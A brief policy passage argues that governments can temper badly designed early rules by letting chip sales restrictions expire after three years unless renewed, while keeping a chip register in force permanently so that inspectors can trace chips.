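Governments can limit the damage from bad early rules by varying how long measures last. Restrictions on chip sales could lapse after three years unless legislators renewed them, so that officials had to show the restrictions were still useful. A chip register should continue without a renewal vote, because inspectors might be unable to trace chips sold during a gap of even a year.
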